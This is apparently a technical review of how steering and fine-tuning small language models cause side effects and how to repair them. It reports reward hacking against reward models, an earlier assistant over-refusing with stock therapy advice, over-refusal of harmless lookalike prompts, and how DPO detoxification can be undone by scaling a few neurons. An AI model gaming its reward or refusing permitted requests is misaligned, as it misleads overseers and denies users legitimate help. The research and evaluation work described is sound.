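Solaiman and Dennison write in their abstract that the method works across a broad range of model sizes without compromising capability, but they checked capability only on the 175-billion-parameter model. They chose it because its scores were highest, which would make any damage easier to see. Most of its scores stayed within one percentage point of the original model's. That doesn't show that the 125M, 350M and 760M models kept their capabilities, and the alignment tax (loss of capability from alignment training) that Bai and colleagues later measured occurred in small models.

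### New formats, tasks and languages

Steering often fails when the format changes. In one example from *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (2024), a system prompt told Llama 2 7B never to let users change its goals. A steering vector made the model choose the opposite answer in a multiple-choice question. Without the options, the same vector no longer had that effect on the same question.

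This is only one example, but larger experiments found similar results. Gao and colleagues compared the two formats on Llama 2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, using 918 written replies, and found that they could lead to different conclusions about the same vector. Raj found that settings that worked on new multiple-choice questions transferred inconsistently to free text.

*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) found that the method that did best on multiple-choice questions also did best on most open-ended ones. But methods can keep the same ranking even if all of them work less well on open-ended questions. Multiple-choice tests may therefore be good enough for choosing between methods, while deciding whether to use the steered model requires testing it on free text.

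Longer tasks differ even more from the training examples. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) computed vectors for 36 writing styles from answers to short questions, then used them on summaries and emails in two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Many styles became much weaker, especially in summaries. Writing in the second person transferred poorly in both models, while the style of a tweet became stronger. Different judges scored the short answers and the longer tasks on different scales, so some of the apparent change may come from the scoring.

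Single-turn tests can also overstate how much a model has improved in conversation. Bai and colleagues scored successive versions of a 52-billion-parameter model on held-out conversations, in which the model wrote only the last reply. The scores suggested a larger improvement than people saw when they talked to the same versions. Much of the discrepancy arose because a model's earlier replies shape what the user writes next. A simple multi-turn test for the household assistant would put two harmless questions about cleaning before the dangerous request.

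Whether steering carries over to another language depends on the behaviour. Li, Yong and Bach (*Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, 2024) used DPO on 24,576 English pairs to make models write less toxic text, then tested them in 17 languages. They sampled 25 continuations of each prompt and counted the prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation.

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO |
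|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3 billion) | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM (1.7 billion) | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM (7.1 billion) | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 55.5% | 21.4% |

The larger models improved less than the smaller ones, probably because Li and colleagues trained all of the smaller models' parameters but under 2% of the larger models' parameters. In mGPT, the effect was weakest in Hindi, Korean and Czech. Li and colleagues suggest that mGPT's representations of these languages are less similar to those of English. They also found that how well a model matches sentences with their translations predicts how far the training carries over to other languages.

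In earlier work, training models to refuse malicious instructions did not carry over well to other languages. An assistant steered to refuse in English therefore needs testing in every language its users speak. But if the unsteered model can barely write Hindi, a failure in Hindi is not evidence of overfitting.

### Prompts and judges from other sources

Testing on prompts written by other authors shows whether the model relies on writing habits that the steering data shares with all the tests more similar to it. FalseReject's test set can't show this because it comes from the same generator as its training data. The judge can also be too closely related to the steering data, as Pant's reward model was.

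Bai and colleagues devised a way to measure this second problem in RLHF:

1. Split the preference data into two halves and train a separate reward model on each.
2. Train the language model to raise its score from reward model A.
3. At intervals, score its replies with both A and B.

While the scores from reward models A and B rise together, the language model is probably learning something that both halves of the data support. If A's score keeps rising and B's falls behind, the language model is exploiting quirks of A. Scores from different reward models have no common zero point, so Bai and colleagues subtracted each reward model's average score on a fixed set of held-out examples before comparing the scores.

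Bai and colleagues ran the test with models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The scores agreed at first but eventually diverged at every size, after about 150,000 training samples in their main example. Larger reward models were more robust. When each language model was trained against a reward model of its own size, those with small reward models eventually scored poorly when judged by the 52-billion-parameter reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which used a 1.2-billion-parameter language model, later found that the effect also changes smoothly with the size of the reward model.

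An earlier version of Bai and colleagues' assistant gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive. For example, it recommended therapy to people who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues think it had over-optimised for harmlessness, since a stock reply is an easy way to get a high score on hostile prompts.

The split test can miss errors that both reward models share. If the people who labelled the data preferred long answers, both models would reward length, so this error wouldn't make their scores diverge. Bai and colleagues say the test isn't conclusive for this reason. Having people compare versions of the model is more reliable, but slower and more expensive.

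A similar check for a small model trained with DPO would be to train it on half of the pairs and score its replies with two reward models, one trained on each half. This needn't take much computing power, since *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) used reward models with only 44M parameters. But small reward models were much less robust in Bai and colleagues' test, so people should check a sample of the scores. The 150,000-sample figure shouldn't be used as a safe limit for other set-ups.

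### What DPO changed inside GPT-2 medium

A model can pass all of these tests and still be easy to push back to its old behaviour. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest example below one billion parameters. It used DPO to train GPT-2 medium (355M) to write less toxic text. The training data was 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences, and training stopped improving after about 6,000 pairs. On 1,199 prompts that other researchers had chosen for drawing out extremely toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose slightly, from 21.7 to 23.3.

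To see what had changed, they looked at the neurons in each layer. A layer's neurons together add this to the residual stream *x*:

$$\sum_i \phi(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

The key vector *k<sub>i</sub>* determines how strongly neuron *i* responds to *x*, and the value vector *v<sub>i</sub>* is what the neuron adds when it responds. The function *φ* lets positive responses through and nearly blocks negative ones. Lee and colleagues found neurons whose value vectors make insults and swear words more likely.

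DPO left the toxic neurons in place. The weights before and after training had a cosine similarity above 0.99 throughout the network. Many tiny weight changes had shifted the residual stream so that the toxic neurons responded less. If a neuron's response, *k<sub>i</sub>* · *x*, fell from 2 to 0.2 after training, multiplying its key vector *k<sub>i</sub>* by 10 would bring the response back to 2. When Lee and colleagues multiplied the key vectors of seven neurons by 10, the toxicity score returned to 0.458 and perplexity stayed the same.

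In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, later revised part of this explanation. They set the 256 most toxic neurons in the original GPT-2 medium to their average activations after DPO. This lowered the score from 0.545 to 0.465 on a different toxicity scale. Full DPO lowered it to 0.210, so quieting the toxic neurons accounts for only about 24% of the effect. In three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, the share was between 2.5% and 16.5%.

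The rest of the reduction in toxicity came from small shifts across all the neurons. About half of them began to contribute less to toxicity and the others more, but the net effect was a reduction. According to both papers, the weights barely moved and the toxic neurons are still there. Yang and colleagues suggest that a small disturbance anywhere in the network might bring the old behaviour back, which is plausible but goes beyond what they tested.

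This kind of shallow change is different from overfitting. The GPT-2 model was trained on continuations of Wikipedia sentences and still wrote less toxic text on prompts from another source, so it had generalised. But a small edit could undo the training, and testing on more distant prompts won't necessarily reveal that. A better test is to fine-tune a copy of the steered model on a few hundred ordinary examples and repeat the safety tests, since such fine-tuning made Fraser and colleagues' models less safe.

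Which problem matters more depends on who can change the model. If the household assistant's weights stay fixed on the phone, its developers should worry mainly about overfitting. If they publish the weights for others to fine-tune, they need to test for both problems.

### Traces of the steering data in unrelated text

Some overfitting leaves a mark that is visible without any test of the target behaviour. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models that other researchers or they themselves had fine-tuned on one narrow subject, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. The models had between 1 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers ran each model and its original version on the first few tokens of 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference in activations at a middle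 layer:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{tuned}}_{j}(x_n) - h^{\text{original}}_{j}(x_n)\right)$$

Here *x<sub>n</sub>* is one of the *N* texts and *j* is the position of the token. The texts were unrelated to the training subject, but when Minder and colleagues translated the difference into tokens, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 were relevant to that subject. When they used the difference as a steering vector, the fine-tuned model brought up its training subject in reply to unrelated requests. For example, when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model trained on financial advice recommended high-growth stocks.

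An AI agent that saw these activation results and could ask each model five questions identified the broad subject of the training data for 91% of the models. An agent that could ask 50 questions but didn't see the activation results identified it for 39%. Ordinary questioning can therefore miss what a model has learned from its training data.

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can lower its loss by leaning towards baking whatever the prompt. To test this, they removed the change along that direction from three fine-tuned models. All three became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. Two of them, a Qwen and a Llama model, became better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the trace is overfitting. The third, Gemma 3 1B, became slightly worse, but it also became worse when they removed the change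 along other directions, so its result is hard to interpret.

Broad training for conversation left little or no trace, and mixing unrelated text into the narrow data weakened it. This makes the method useful as a diagnostic for a fine-tuned small model:

1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on the first five tokens of a few thousand unrelated texts, and average the difference at a middle layer.
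2. Add that difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers about 20 ordinary questions, at the highest strength that keeps the text coherent.
3. Do the same with the control model, and read both sets of replies.

If the household assistant starts warning about bombs when someone asks for a pancake recipe, its training has probably taught it to warn about danger whatever the topic. That would be a reason to recheck over-refusal and the tests on new topics. Such a trace of the training subject doesn't prove that the model will fail those tests, because it can still have learned the behaviour. Finding no trace doesn't prove that it learned the behaviour, especially after training on only a few hundred examples. Minder and colleagues used 40,000 documents for some of their models and found that smaller amounts left weaker traces. They tested no models below one billion parameters.

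The diagnostic doesn't suit activation steering. Steering adds the same vector to unrelated text by design, so the difference would mostly reflect that vector. Variations on the diagnostic now exist for fine-tuned models. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) estimates how the difference would affect the model's final layer, then translates the result into words. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the two models' scores for possible next tokens on unrelated text. It may be the easiest version to try on a small model because it needs only the models' ordinary output scores.

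## Repairing the damage: what each remedy fixes and what it costs

Most side effects of steering have a known remedy, but nearly every remedy weakens the intended change or adds work. The right remedy depends on which test the model failed and whether its developers fine-tuned it or added a steering vector.

| Damage | Remedy after fine-tuning | Remedy for a steering vector |
|---|---|---|
| Capability loss | Average the old and new weights, or retrain with general text mixed in | Rotate the activations instead of adding to them, or protect the model's attention |
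| Over-refusal | Retrain with harmless lookalikes, or limit refusals of each safe prompt | Steer only where the concept is present |
| Spillover | Penalise drift from the original model | Steer only where the concept is present |
| Overfitting to the steering data | Stop earlier, and use more varied examples | Recompute the vector from more varied examples |

### Mixing general text into the steering data

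Adding some of the model's original training text to the steering data puts the abilities that fine-tuning would otherwise erase back into the loss. If a share *p* of the training examples is general text, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-p)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{steering}} + p\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{general}}$$

Bethune and colleagues mixed general text into the training data at shares from 0.1% to 5%, in models from 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters. A share of about 1% prevented most of the forgetting and barely affected how well the models learned the new text. In their formula for forgetting, mixing in a share *p* of general text has the same effect as multiplying the number of parameters by 1 + *Bp*. For Stack Exchange text, *B* is 892, so a model trained with 1% general text forgets about as much as a model ten times its size trained without any. For mathematics problems, *B*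 is 9,135 and the factor is 92.

This table extends the earlier calculation for 3 million tokens of fine-tuning data. It gives the predicted rise in loss on general text.

| Model size | Stack Exchange, no mixing | Stack Exchange, 1% mixed in | Mathematics, no mixing | Mathematics, 1% mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 109M | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| 334M | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 1.27 billion | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

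Small models gain the most from mixing in general text because they forget the most without it. Nearly all the forgetting that remains is the constant of 0.05 or 0.06 that Bethune and colleagues attribute to the learning rate. Adding more general text won't remove it, but a lower learning rate might.

The variety of the general text matters as well as its share. In one typical run, the model had trained on about 600,000 tokens of general text by its best checkpoint. When Bethune and colleagues limited the supply of general text in longer runs, the model trained on the same passages many times and began to overfit to them too. Steering datasets are usually much smaller than any they tested. With 500 examples of 200 tokens each, a 1% share of general text is only 1,000 tokens per pass, or about two pages. Starting at 5% is safer and adds very little training time.

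Including 1% general text in the fine-tuning data may not always be enough to prevent forgetting. Bethune and colleagues estimate that small models fine-tuned on scientific papers lost up to 80% of their progress from pretraining, and the chart's caption refers to a set-up that already included 1% general text.

Developers often don't publish their original training text. A public collection of web text is the obvious substitute, though Bethune and colleagues tested only the original text. Web text also won't preserve what a chat model learned in later training, so it makes sense to mix in the unsteered model's own replies to ordinary requests, since Fraser and colleagues found that training a model on its own answers did much less harm.

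### Stopping at an earlier checkpoint

As fine-tuning continues, the loss on the training examples approaches zero, while the loss on held-out examples of the same kind falls and then rises. Stopping when the held-out loss is lowest therefore limits overfitting. However, the held-out loss does not measure other damage, such as the loss on general text, which rises throughout fine-tuning.

A better rule is to save about ten checkpoints, run the side-effect tests on each with the tuning prompts, and keep the earliest one that reaches the target. At 16-bit precision, each checkpoint of a 350M model takes about 0.7 GB.

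This only works if the intended change appears before the damage. That may often be true of emergent misalignment, as the title *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* suggests. It is less likely to be true of over-refusal, because Lu and colleagues saw refusals of harmful prompts rise together with refusals of harmless prompts that resemble them.

Different abilities can also start to decline at different points in training. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained OpenLLaMA-3B to score higher with a reward model. Its translation and reading comprehension scores fell as the reward rose, but its common-sense scores improved at first and fell later. A checkpoint that shows no decline on one test may therefore already have declined on another.

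### Averaging the weights from before and after training

Weight averaging keeps only part of the change that fine-tuning made:

$$\theta = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_0 + \lambda\,\theta_1$$

Here *θ*₀ stands for the original weights, *θ*₁ for the fine-tuned weights and *λ* for the share of the change to keep. If fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.10 to 0.30, then *λ* = 0.2 sets it to 0.14. With LoRA, multiplying the added weights by *λ* has the same effect. Averaging needs no further training, so trying another value of *λ* takes only the time to test it.

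Averaging the two models should give a good trade-off because, as with weak activation steering, the loss on general text should rise roughly with the square of a small change. Keeping half the change would therefore cause about a quarter of the damage. Lin and colleagues explain the trade-off differently, suggesting that the two models rely on partly different features and that the average can use both. When they averaged only the lowest third of OpenLLaMA-3B's layers, the reward and the ability scores both improved.

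Across a range of settings, averaging gave a better trade-off than early stopping, LoRA or penalties on weight changes. It also beat mixing in pretraining text on common-sense questions and translation, even when the mixture had four times as much pretraining text as alignment data, but it did not beat mixing on reading comprehension. This is consistent with the findings of Bethune and colleagues, who measured average loss on web text, because a mixture can keep that average low and still contain too little French to preserve translation.

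Lin and colleagues recommend *λ* = 0.2. On a 7-billion-parameter model trained with DPO, they also tried a different *λ* for each third of the network, averaging 0.2. The model's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 8.1% to 9.3%, and its reading score from 37.5 to 38.9. But 0.2 is not the best setting for every model. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) reports that a sweep selected 0.6 after SFT.

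The direct evidence below one billion parameters is inconclusive. Li (2026), in *L20-Edu-135M*, tested six values of the averaging weight *λ* on a 135M model, including 0 and 1, and selected 0.875. The average score on six benchmarks stayed between 41.3% and 41.5%, with no clear pattern. SFT had lowered the score by only 0.03 points, so there was almost nothing to repair, and the experiment shows only that averaging did little harm to benchmark scores. Li didn't consider chat quality when choosing *λ*, so the selected model may have lost some of what SFT taught it.

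### Penalising drift from the original model

DPO's reference model limits drift only on the steering data. A drift penalty can cover other prompts, chosen because the model's behaviour on them should stay the same:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{steering}} + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot|x)\big)\Big]$$

The average runs over the chosen prompts, *π*₀ is the original model, and *γ* sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Suppose the original model gives "yes" a probability of 90% and "no" 10%. The divergence is zero if the fine-tuned model keeps those probabilities, and 0.31 if it moves to 60% and 40%.

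Adding examples of good behaviour to the steering data is simpler than using a KL penalty, but it worked less well in a 2025 experiment on Qwen3-8B. Researchers fine-tuned the model on harmful medical advice and tried to stop the bad behaviour from spreading beyond medicine. Mixing about 300 helpful, honest and harmless replies into the training data didn't prevent the spread. Giving those replies much more weight did, but the model then learned less of the target behaviour. A KL penalty on the same replies gave a better trade-off than either approach and also beat several more complicated methods.

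This is probably because a model can learn to imitate 300 particular replies without changing how it behaves elsewhere, while the penalty compares all its next-token probabilities with the original model's. The test was slightly unfair to the added examples, because Qwen3-8B had not written the replies and some of them were only better than a bad alternative. Replies sampled from the original model might have helped more.

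In a related experiment on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, example prompts mainly protected behaviour on similar subjects. So if the household assistant has started agreeing that bleach and ammonia are safe to mix, the penalty should cover false claims about cleaning as well as capital cities.

Lin and colleagues found a KL penalty less effective than averaging on OpenLLaMA-3B, but they applied it only to the prompts used in training. A drift penalty requires running the original model on the chosen prompts, which adds little compute at 350M parameters. It also preserves the original model's faults, so it is a poor choice for a raw pretrained model that already behaved badly on those prompts.

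### Setting a separate limit on refusals of safe prompts

The usual remedy for over-refusal is to add harmless counterexamples to the training data, but ordinary fine-tuning minimises an average, which can be low even when the model fails on a few prompts. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of refusing each of 95 safe prompts and a 90% chance of refusing each of five others. Its average refusal rate is about 5.5%, which is within a 10% limit, but anyone who asks one of those five questions will usually be refused.

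Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, set a limit for each prompt instead. Their method keeps the model's replies to ordinary instructions close to those of a helpful reference model, subject to two conditions:

$$\pi_\theta(r|x) \ge \varepsilon_U \;\text{ for every unsafe } x, \qquad \pi_\theta(r|x) \le \varepsilon_S \;\text{ for every safe } x$$

Here *r* is a refusal, and *ε<sub>U</sub>* and *ε<sub>S</sub>* are the chosen limits. Each training example has its own weight, which grows while the model breaks that example's limit, so training concentrates on the prompts that still fail. A method that limits only the average has one weight for all examples, so it pushes just as hard on prompts the model already handles well.

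With the method, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model refused every unsafe test prompt, and its win rate on ordinary instructions fell by 5%. With an average limit or a baseline method, the win rate fell by 9% at the same refusal rate. Among the worst 5% of test examples, the average violation was 0.09 instead of 0.31. The method also greatly reduced the worst violations in ModernBERT-base, which has about 150 million parameters, but that model ranks passages and doesn't write text.

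Strict limits can cause trouble when the data contains mislabelled or impossible examples, so Hounie and colleagues let the method relax individual limits in exchange for a penalty. But in one comparison, the share of harmless responses fell from 96% with strict limits to 77% and then 60% as they lowered the penalty.

For a small model, this is worth trying only after counterexamples have failed, because it needs custom training code and several new settings. It also limits the probability of a given refusal, so a model could still refuse with different wording. Hounie and colleagues measured helpfulness on ordinary instructions, so they didn't show how often the model refused harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

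### Choosing the steered activation that disturbs least

Steering vectors damage abilities partly because moving an activation in one direction also changes how strongly it represents other things. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, look for the new activation that reaches the target with the least disturbance. The derivation has five steps:

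1. Scale the original activation *h* and the target direction *d* to length one. Look for a new activation *x*, also of length one, with a chosen similarity *c* to the target, so that *d* · *x* = *c*.
2. For any other feature with direction *f*, steering changes its strength by *f* · (*x* − *h*).
3. Square that change, so that rises and falls both count, and average over all the other features. This gives the collateral damage:

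$$J(x) = (x-h)^{\top}\,\Sigma\,(x-h), \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[ff^{\top}]$$

4. Nobody has a full list of a model's features, so estimate Σ from activations *a* on ordinary text, as the average of *aa*<sup>⊤</sup>. Directions that the model uses heavily then cost more to disturb.
5. Rotate *h* straight towards *d* until the similarity is *c*. Then take small steps that reduce *J* without changing the length or the similarity, and finally restore the activation's original length.

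A three-dimensional example shows what the last step can achieve. Let *h* = (0, 1, 0), *d* = (1, 0, 0) and *c* = 0.6. Plain rotation gives *x* = (0.6, 0.8, 0). If the only other feature is *f* = (0.6, 0, 0.8), the rotation raises that feature by 0.36. The point (0.6, 0.66, −0.45) has the same length and the same similarity to the target as *x*, but leaves the feature unchanged. With more features to protect, the best point is a compromise between them.

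Nguyen and colleagues steered four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters towards answering harmful requests. At the same success rate, their method scored up to 20% higher on general tests than adding a vector did. Plain rotation was nearly as good, with average accuracy less than half a point from the full method's in every model, though each test had only 100 questions. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from preserving the activation's length, and plain rotation is easier to try first. The full method made generation 0.9% to 4% slower. For GPT-2, Σ has 768 × 768 entries per layer, so memory is not a problem.

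### Keeping attention on the important words

A transformer layer uses attention to decide which earlier tokens matter for the current one. Each attention head gives the current token a query vector *q* and every available token a key vector *k*, and a larger *q* · *k* means more attention. Some methods steer by adding a vector *r* to the query. The score of token *a* relative to token *b* then changes by

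$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{m}}\; r\cdot(k_a-k_b)$$

where *m* is the length of the query vector's list of numbers. If *a* is the price in an arithmetic problem and *b* is a comma, a negative value draws attention away from the price. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, describe a steered model that claimed a problem didn't give the cost of a pizza, although it did.

Their remedy is key-orthogonal projection. On ordinary tasks, they find the few tokens that receive 80% of each head's attention and collect the differences between those tokens' keys and the others'. They then remove the main directions of difference, the columns of a matrix *U*, from the steering vector:

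$$\tilde r = (I - UU^{\top})\,r$$

If the important difference between keys were (1, 0), removing it from a steering vector of (1, 1) would leave (0, 1). Luo and colleagues make this change only in the 20% of heads most likely to stop attending to important tokens. Removing every difference between keys from the vector would protect attention completely but also eliminate the steering effect.

In Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary query steering lowered the average score on four ability tests by 33 points, and projection reduced that loss to 4 points. Arithmetic accuracy was 75% before steering, 23% with ordinary query steering and 67% with projection. Projection kept over 95% of the steering effect. It needs a calibration set, but as few as 250 examples were useful.

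Projection doesn't directly repair standard steering, which adds a vector to the residual stream, because that vector changes keys and other parts of the network as well as queries. Anyone steering this way would have to switch to query steering to use projection. Luo and colleagues tested no model smaller than 8 billion parameters.

### Steering only where the concept is present

Instead of giving every prompt the same push, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, adjust the strength for each token. For an added vector, the method amounts to

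$$h' = h + g(h)\,\alpha v, \qquad g(h) = \sigma(w\cdot h + b)$$

The gate *g* is a small classifier at each steered layer. It outputs a value near 1 when the activation resembles those from text with the unwanted concept, and near 0 when it resembles those from ordinary text. The researchers trained it on 32 toxic sentences and 32 neutral ones. With so few sentences and hundreds of numbers per activation, a classifier can separate the two sets by chance, so they first reduced each activation to five numbers.

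They compared toxicity at settings that raised perplexity by at most 5% and lowered MMLU by at most 3%.

| Model | Toxicity, unsteered | Constant strength | Per-token strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 25.5% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18.5% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.4% | 14.2% | 9.8% |

The gate adds negligible computation, but it works only if the model represents the two kinds of text differently. If a 350M model gives "kill the mould" and "kill my neighbour" similar activations, the gate will open for both. The neutral sentences should therefore include harmless lookalikes such as "kill the mould", and the gate's accuracy on new lookalikes will show whether the method could reduce over-refusal.

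### A worked example

Suppose the household assistant's developers have fine-tuned it on 500 refusals. Before training, they set a minimum for refusals of harmful requests, and maximums for refusals of harmless requests that resemble them and for the rise in loss on general text. The figures here are invented.

| Model | Harmful refused | Lookalikes refused | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Limit* | *at least 80%* | *at most 20%* | *at most 0.05* |
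| Original | 40% | 6% | 0 |
| Control, trained on neutral data | 43% | 8% | 0.11 |
| Fine-tuned | 94% | 34% | 0.16 |
| Fine-tuned, *λ* = 0.75 | 86% | 25% | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuned, *λ* = 0.5 | 66% | 15% | 0.04 |
| Retrained on better data | 91% | 15% | 0.06 |
| Retrained, *λ* = 0.9 | 88% | 13% | 0.05 |

The fine-tuned model meets its safety target but fails both side-effect tests. The developers try averaging first because it needs no training, but it isn't enough here. At *λ* = 0.75 the model still fails both tests, and at 0.5 it no longer refuses enough harmful requests.

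The control model shows most of the rise in loss but almost none of the over-refusal, so the training procedure is causing most of the forgetting and the refusal examples are causing the over-refusal. Retraining from the original weights with 500 harmless lookalike prompts and 5% general text addresses both problems, leaving only the loss slightly too high. Keeping 90% of the weight change then brings the loss within the limit.

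They then need to retest everything, including what passed before. Averaging can weaken refusal most where it was already fragile, so the retest should include harmful requests inside stories and in other languages. It should also cover instruction following and agreement with false claims, since training on lookalikes teaches the model to comply. The final test should use prompts that were not used to make these choices. With 300 lookalikes, a refusal rate of 13% has a 95% interval of about 10% to 17%, which is safely under the limit. Repeating the whole procedure with two more seeds would show whether the first run was lucky.

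### When to stop steering

If the better data, a sweep over *λ* and a few seeds still produce no model within the limits, further tuning will mostly find settings that pass by luck. There are three alternatives, and each should undergo the same tests as the steered model.

A prompt is the easiest remedy to try and undo, so it is worth testing before any steering. It suits simple changes of style or scope, such as answering only household questions. It is less reliable for safety in a model that follows instructions poorly, and long prompts can lower a small model's scores on other tasks.

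An external filter makes more sense when the assistant is useful but can't learn to refuse selectively. A separate classifier checks each request or reply and leaves the assistant's weights unchanged, which prevents capability loss. However, the classifier takes extra memory and time, and a crude filter will block the mould question just as an over-refusing model would.

A larger model is the better choice when the small one lacks the ability that steering depends on. Signs of this are that a classifier can't use the small model's activations to separate harmful requests from harmless lookalikes, or that the model gets the household questions wrong even without steering. If the device can run a model of 1 to 4 billion parameters, switching may take less work than another round of repairs.
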